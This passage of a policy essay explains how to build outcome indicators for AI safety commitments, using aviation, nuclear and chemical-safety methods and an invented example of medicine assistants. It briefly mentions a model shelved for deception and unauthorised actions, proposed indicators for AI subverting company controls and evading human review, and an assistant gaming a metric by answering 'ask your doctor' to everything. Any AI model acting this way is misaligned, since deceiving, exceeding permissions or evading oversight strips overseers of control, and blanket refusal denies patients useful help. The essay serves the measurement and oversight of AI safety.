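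The decision suggests that test results can stop a release at OpenAI. The White House commitments never required this. The evidence linking the decision to any public pledge is much weaker. In Seoul, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below a threshold. The reported problems were deception and unauthorised actions that failed to meet the company's own standard, which OpenAI could have set without signing anything. Records showing that it introduced or raised the standard to meet the pledge would be good evidence of a connection.

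A single cancellation also doesn't show whether the company released other models that failed its standard. Newspapers report when a company shelves a model, but a company has little reason to announce that it released one despite a failed test. Outsiders would need a list of every model that failed the standard and what the company did with each. Without it, they couldn't distinguish a company that shelved all three of its failing models from one that shelved three of thirty.

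## How to build an outcome indicator for a safety commitment

A useful indicator would be a list of every model that failed a company's safety standard, with what the company did about each one. The company could easily distort this list by leaving out models that only its own staff use, describing a failed test as a trial run, or changing the standard between two models. Whoever designs the indicator should therefore put in writing which models and tests count, and which standard applies, before any results arrive. After that, everyone involved will know which definitions suit them.

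Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have measured safety for decades, and their manuals cover much of what the designer of an AI indicator needs to know. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) advises airlines and governments to write down six things for each indicator: what it measures, its purpose, its unit and method of calculation, who collects the data and acts on them, where the data come from, and how often someone reviews them. For AI, the designer also has to define which systems count and how to measure their use. Aviation indicators don't require this extra step because people already agree on what an aircraft is and how many took off.

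The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators* (2008) is for public authorities that deal with chemical accidents. It advises them to begin by asking what success would look like, and warns that many organisations ask what they can measure instead of what they should measure.

One of the OECD's fictional examples shows how strong the temptation is to measure an agency's work instead of its results. A government agency decides that success would mean fewer chemical accidents. Its staff then note that accidents are rare and have many causes besides poor inspection, so they consider measuring how well factories comply with the rules. They finally choose the percentage of factories due for inspection that were inspected. The OECD presents this as an outcome indicator, although it measures the agency's own work.

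### What to specify

The table gives a full specification for the medicine assistants. All the figures for them in this section are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | AI assistants that answer questions about medicines pose no unreasonable safety risk |
| Systems | Every assistant or general chatbot that holds at least 10,000 conversations a month about medicines in the country |
| Event | An answer that could put a patient in hospital or worse, in the judgement of two pharmacists who don't know which assistant gave it |
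| Exposure | All conversations about medicines |
| Data | A hidden test, hospital records and developers' usage logs |
| Verification | The testing institute runs the test, and the health regulator inspects the logs |
| Baseline | The institute's first year of testing |
| Target | By the third year, no more dangerous answers than pharmacists on a telephone helpline give to the same questions |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent interval beside every estimate |
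| Revision | Once a year, with the old and new definitions in use side by side for the following year |

The target is the hardest entry to write, because OECD Principle 1.4 rules out "unreasonable" risk without defining it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes grading policies from 1 to 5 on whether they set measurable objectives. Principle 1.4 would probably get a 2, the grade for vague objectives that are difficult to measure.

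A comparison can give the word a meaning. Suppose pharmacists on the helpline give dangerous answers to 2 per cent of a set of difficult questions, and patients who search the web reach a dangerous conclusion on 6 per cent. An assistant that fails on 4 per cent is worse than the helpline and better than the web search. Which comparison is fair depends on what patients would otherwise do and how much risk a society accepts in return for quick, free advice, so it can't be settled by statistics.

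Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should make such choices through a democratic process. In American aviation, for example, the regulator rather than the manufacturers decided that catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes that regulators set the limits, and that companies be required to demonstrate that their models stay within them.

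An indicator's result can also depend on how it defines the systems it covers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight. An indicator that counts models only once they go on sale would therefore miss the period in which a frontier model may be most dangerous. That omission matters a great deal for the Seoul commitments, though little for medicine assistants.

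A specification should name the auditor and say who selects them, who pays them, and who decides what to publish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator that counts only harm can reveal a problem only after people have been hurt. ICAO recommends combining lagging indicators, which measure events that have already happened, with leading indicators, which measure what an organisation does to prevent them. It also uses precursors, which are minor events that can develop into serious ones. It classes these as lagging because they have already happened, but they serve as warning signs.

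| | Aircraft that run off the runway | Medicine assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading (prevention) | Share of pilots trained in stabilised approaches | Share of updates that developers test before release |
| Precursor (warning sign) | Unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings | Dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations |
| Lagging (harm or accident) | Runway excursions per 1,000 landings | Patients harmed per million conversations |

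ICAO advises organisations to choose the lagging indicator first and then look for leading ones connected to it. The order matters because every leading indicator rests on a prediction about the lagging one. If all pilots complete their training and just as many aircraft still leave the runway, either the training doesn't work or something else causes the accidents. Governments that count AI strategies rarely name the harm the strategies should reduce, so nobody can test whether the strategies reduce it.

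Several recent proposals concern warning signs for advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats, and grades severity up to level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, a co-author's summary also published by the institute, says the report identifies seven patterns of behaviour that could signal a progression towards loss of control if observers saw them consistently.

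In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose indicators for AI companies that use AI to do their own research. These include incidents in which AI systems subvert the company's controls, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI's mistakes escape human review. No single measure is reliable, so they recommend reading them together. For example, a rise in high-stakes decisions made by AI is more worrying if defects in AI's work are also becoming more common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests also measuring the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents can complete and how much companies use autonomous agents in safety-relevant work.

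Other new proposals stay closer to what governments already count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses indicators such as testing tools, official guidance, legal requirements and companies' progress reports on their commitments. Its red-team results for particular models are closer to an outcome measure.

### Key risk indicators and thresholds

Campos and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, borrowed a method from older industries for turning a general limit on risk into something a company can check. It has three parts:

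- The risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer must not exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity per year.
- A key risk indicator measures the source of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks.
- A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get round them.

The two indicators have paired thresholds. When a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, the developer has to stop development until they do. In a fictional example, a model that solves 60 per cent of Cybench tasks requires a specified level of security against theft to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent. If regulators tolerated more risk, weaker security would be enough for the same model.

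This is much easier to check than a promise to prevent "severe" harm, and some developers are close to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's later scoring of company frameworks, describes a developer that scores its risks out of 64 before and after applying safeguards but does not say what score the remaining risk must stay below. The developer would need to add only one number for each type of risk.

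The link between a test score and a real disaster is the weak point. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts to estimate it but acknowledge that current methods make this difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that tests of what a model can do "alone cannot express risk", because risk also depends on who uses the model and what protections exist. For indicators of AI ethics, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly found no clear criteria for deciding what level of a measure indicates a hazard or how severe the hazard is.

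The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested its proposed indicators before relying on them. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how it compared them with earlier ratings of 17 plants. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were less effective at identifying average ones. AI researchers could similarly test their indicators by checking whether systems with bad scores later cause more confirmed failures in use.

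### Four measures for one promise

No single number can show whether medicine assistants are reasonably safe, so the specification needs four.

The **tested failure rate** is the share of answers that pharmacists judge dangerous. The institute collects 5,000 answers to hidden, difficult questions, drawn from each tested assistant in proportion to its use. This measure detects faults before anyone gets hurt, but the difficult questions make the rate much higher than it would be in ordinary conversations.

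**Severity-weighted incident rate.** The regulator counts patients who came to harm after following an assistant's advice. A minor injury counts as 1 point, a hospital admission as 10, and a death or permanent injury as 100:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{minor}+10\times\text{admissions}+100\times\text{deaths or permanent injuries}}{\text{millions of conversations}}$$

With 100 minor injuries, 10 admissions and one death in 10 million conversations, the rate is 30. One more death would raise it to 40. The regulator should therefore publish the separate counts as well, because chance has a large effect on them and some people will disagree with the weights.

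**Time to fix serious faults.** This indicator is the median time from when someone reports a serious fault to when the assistant passes a retest with new questions. It must include faults that are still open, because otherwise a developer could get a better result by never attempting the difficult repairs. Suppose developers fixed six faults after 10, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days, and four others have been open for 200 days. The median for the six is 17.5 days, but for all ten it is 27.5.

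**Coverage** is the share of patients' conversations with assistants that involve one the institute has tested in the past year. Counting assistants instead would be misleading, since 25 tested assistants out of 40 could include all the popular ones or none of them.

The government should publish the four indicators separately, because averaging them would let a good score for quick repairs offset a bad score for deaths. It should claim to have kept its promise only if all four meet their targets. If coverage is too low, it should report that no one can tell whether the promise has been kept.

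### A country that spends heavily without result

This country triples its spending over two years.

| | First year | Third year | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's budget | €40 million | €120 million | None |
| Institute's staff | 60 | 180 | None |
| Assistants tested | 25 | 75 | None |
| Dangerous answers in the hidden test | 4.0% | 3.9% | 2% |
| Harm points per million conversations | 30 | 31 | 15 |
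| Median time to fix a serious fault | 90 days | 140 days | 30 days |
| Conversations with tested assistants | 70% | 45% | 90% |

The rows after the first three show that the country missed every target. A report based only on the first three would describe rapid progress, and an index of AI governance might well rank the country higher. The change in the share of dangerous answers is too small to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 independent answers each year, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.9 percentage points to a rise of about 0.7, so the data rule out a fall close to the promised two points.

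The institute tested three times as many assistants, but coverage fell because those assistants were small and patients moved to general chatbots it had never tested.

Dangerous answers might have become more common without the institute, so these figures don't prove that the money achieved nothing. But if their share stayed at about 4 per cent in a similar country without an institute, the government has very little evidence that the extra €80 million a year had any effect.

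### Why inputs and activities still matter

A minister who saw a poor result would want to know what went wrong. Outcome indicators are of little help in finding the cause, as the UN human rights office pointed out, so the OECD advises chemical safety authorities to measure their own activities as well as outcomes.

Suppose the institute's records show that it spent 80 hours on each test in the first year and 30 in the third, and that 40 of its 75 test reports went to developers who never replied. The government could then require developers to respond and have staff focus on testing popular chatbots. If the records had shown thorough tests and prompt replies, the test questions might be at fault. Without such records, a minister might double the budget again or close the institute, and neither would necessarily help.

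Outcome figures can also persuade governments to cut work that was succeeding. In March 2026 the NRC adopted a leaner oversight system that, together with other changes, reduces its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the improved performance of nuclear plants among the reasons, along with new technology and instructions from Congress and the president. The plants may now perform well enough to need fewer inspections, or they may have improved because of the inspections. The NRC can find out which only if it keeps recording both inspection hours and safety results.

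For dangers that have never occurred, indicators of preparation may be the only ones available. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI-related shocks, how well it could respond, and what it is doing to reduce the danger permanently. Examples include active cyber defence and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A government without these safeguards has a weakness it can correct now, regardless of the incident statistics.

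### Disasters are too rare to count

The worst AI risks may never produce useful statistics, because a country might have no AI catastrophe for 20 years and then one that kills thousands. ICAO has the same difficulty with air accidents, and warns that an organisation that has had no accidents may feel safe when it is "perilously close to an accident".

The nuclear industry counts events that are more common than disasters and calculates what they imply about disasters. American plants report the number of unexpected reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about a year at 80 per cent of capacity). A plant with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours scores 3.5.

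| Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Band | Basis for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | None |
| Above 3 | White | About 95 per cent of plants had stayed below it |
| Above 6 | Yellow | Would add about 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk of core damage |
| Above 25 | Red | Would add about 1 in 10,000 per year |

The NRC used models of how reactors fail to set the limits of 6 and 25, so it can act on a rising risk of core damage before any damage occurs.

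This answer works only partly for AI. Engineers know the steps by which a shutdown can lead to a damaged reactor, but nobody has a comparable model of how small failures of an AI agent would lead to a catastrophe. Even the NRC expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning. Counting precursors can show that an AI company's controls are getting worse, but it can't yet produce a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

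### Targets invite cheating

Each indicator should be paired with another that would reveal gaming. For example, an assistant that replied "ask your doctor" to every question would never give a dangerous answer, so an indicator that tracks dangerous answers should be paired with the share of answers that pharmacists consider useful.

The NRC measures how often staff make the right decisions in emergency drills, and a plant must succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to stay in the green band. A plant could reach that figure by using the same few people every time and coaching them through what the NRC calls "dress rehearsals", so the NRC also requires at least 80 per cent of key emergency staff to take part in drills.

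Pairing doesn't solve every problem. Industry representatives warned that counting manual shutdowns might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC tried a different indicator for six months but kept the old one, because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns and fixing it would have made it more complicated. An indicator that counted each withdrawal of a faulty model could similarly make AI companies hesitate to withdraw one. ICAO advises against setting targets for some measures, such as the number of safety reports, because a maximum discourages people from reporting and a minimum encourages them to report trivial matters.

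Pairing also fails if the developer controls the data for both indicators, which is why outside verification matters more than the number of measures.

### Secrecy blocks verification

A regulator can check figures that companies have good reasons to keep from the public. American nuclear operators submit their data every quarter, and the NRC verifies them through inspections. For security results, the NRC publishes only whether each is green or worse. An AI regulator could announce whether a developer met its control threshold without revealing how.

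Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures on AI research confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals offer little protection when few companies contribute. If two developers report a total of 12 incidents, the one that had five knows that the other had seven. Totals also prevent the public from finding out which company broke its promise.

Confidential checks require a regulator with legal access, skilled staff and enough independence for people to trust a verdict they can't examine. Most countries have no such regulator for frontier AI. Even where one exists, testing a model only through its answers may not be enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies suggesting that such tests detect too few risks, while deeper access creates security problems.

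### AI changes faster than the statistics

By the time a regulator has calculated an annual failure rate, developers may have replaced every model it covers. The specification therefore includes all assistants that answer questions about medicines, whichever model they use. Patients care whether these assistants as a group are becoming safer, just as passengers care about the safety of flying in general and not only of one type of aircraft.

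More frequent figures are of limited help because monthly counts vary by chance. At 7 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations, a service with 250,000 conversations a month would produce 17 or 18 dangerous answers a month on average. Even with perfect detection, chance alone could move the monthly count between about 9 and 26.

ICAO describes a way to avoid overreacting to such noise. An organisation calculates the average of its past results and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, and investigates when a new result exceeds the sum of the two. If the last three results were 10, 12 and 14, the trigger is 13.6. If they were 4, 12 and 20, the trigger is 18.5, although the average is still 12. The method therefore gives more leeway to an organisation with an erratic record, a flaw in a safety alarm that a fixed upper limit on the trigger would correct.

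The revision rule covers changes in what counts as a failure. Suppose pharmacists adopt a stricter definition and find 9 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations where the old definition gives 6. Applying both definitions for a year shows that the extra three come from the new one. But if assistants begin to order medicines as well as discuss them, the regulator has no old figure for comparison. It has to start a new series, and for the first year or two it won't know whether the new service is getting safer.

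### Countries don't control foreign models

A small country can't retrain an American or Chinese model, but it can influence which systems its people use and for what. Suppose 80 per cent of patients use an assistant that fails on 6 per cent of test questions and 20 per cent use one that fails on 2 per cent. The average failure rate is 5.2 per cent. If the health service recommends the better assistant and the shares reverse, the average falls to 2.8 per cent, although neither developer has changed anything.

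ICAO advises states to measure their own ability to oversee aviation as well as the safety of the companies they oversee. For AI, the government could fairly be held accountable for coverage, while the failure rate and the time to fix faults would depend on both its work and the developers'.

This reply fails when every assistant on the market uses the same foreign model, or when the danger comes from abroad. For example, a hospital's choice of medical AI assistant does not protect it from a criminal in another country who uses AI to attack its computers.

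### Poorer states can't afford it

Countries with modest budgets can do some safety measurement. *Safety Performance Management* (2023), guidance from Kenya's civil aviation authority (KCAA), refers to ICAO's manual and explains that aviation companies must establish and monitor safety indicators. This is evidence that a poorer state can adopt the international method, but it doesn't show that every company there applies it well.

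The hidden test for medicine assistants needn't be expensive either. If two pharmacists each take two minutes to judge every answer, 5,000 answers would take about 330 hours in total, or roughly two months of one person's work. Several countries could share the questions and the software. The OECD advises public authorities to start with a few indicators and add more as they gain experience.

The incident rate is harder to measure. It requires hospitals that record why patients were admitted, doctors who ask about AI, and developers who hand over usage figures to a government with little bargaining power. A shared test can also miss local problems if it has no questions in the languages patients speak or about the medicines sold in their pharmacies. A poorer country could reasonably begin with the tested failure rate and coverage, as long as it publishes the other two measures as unknown,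 not zero.
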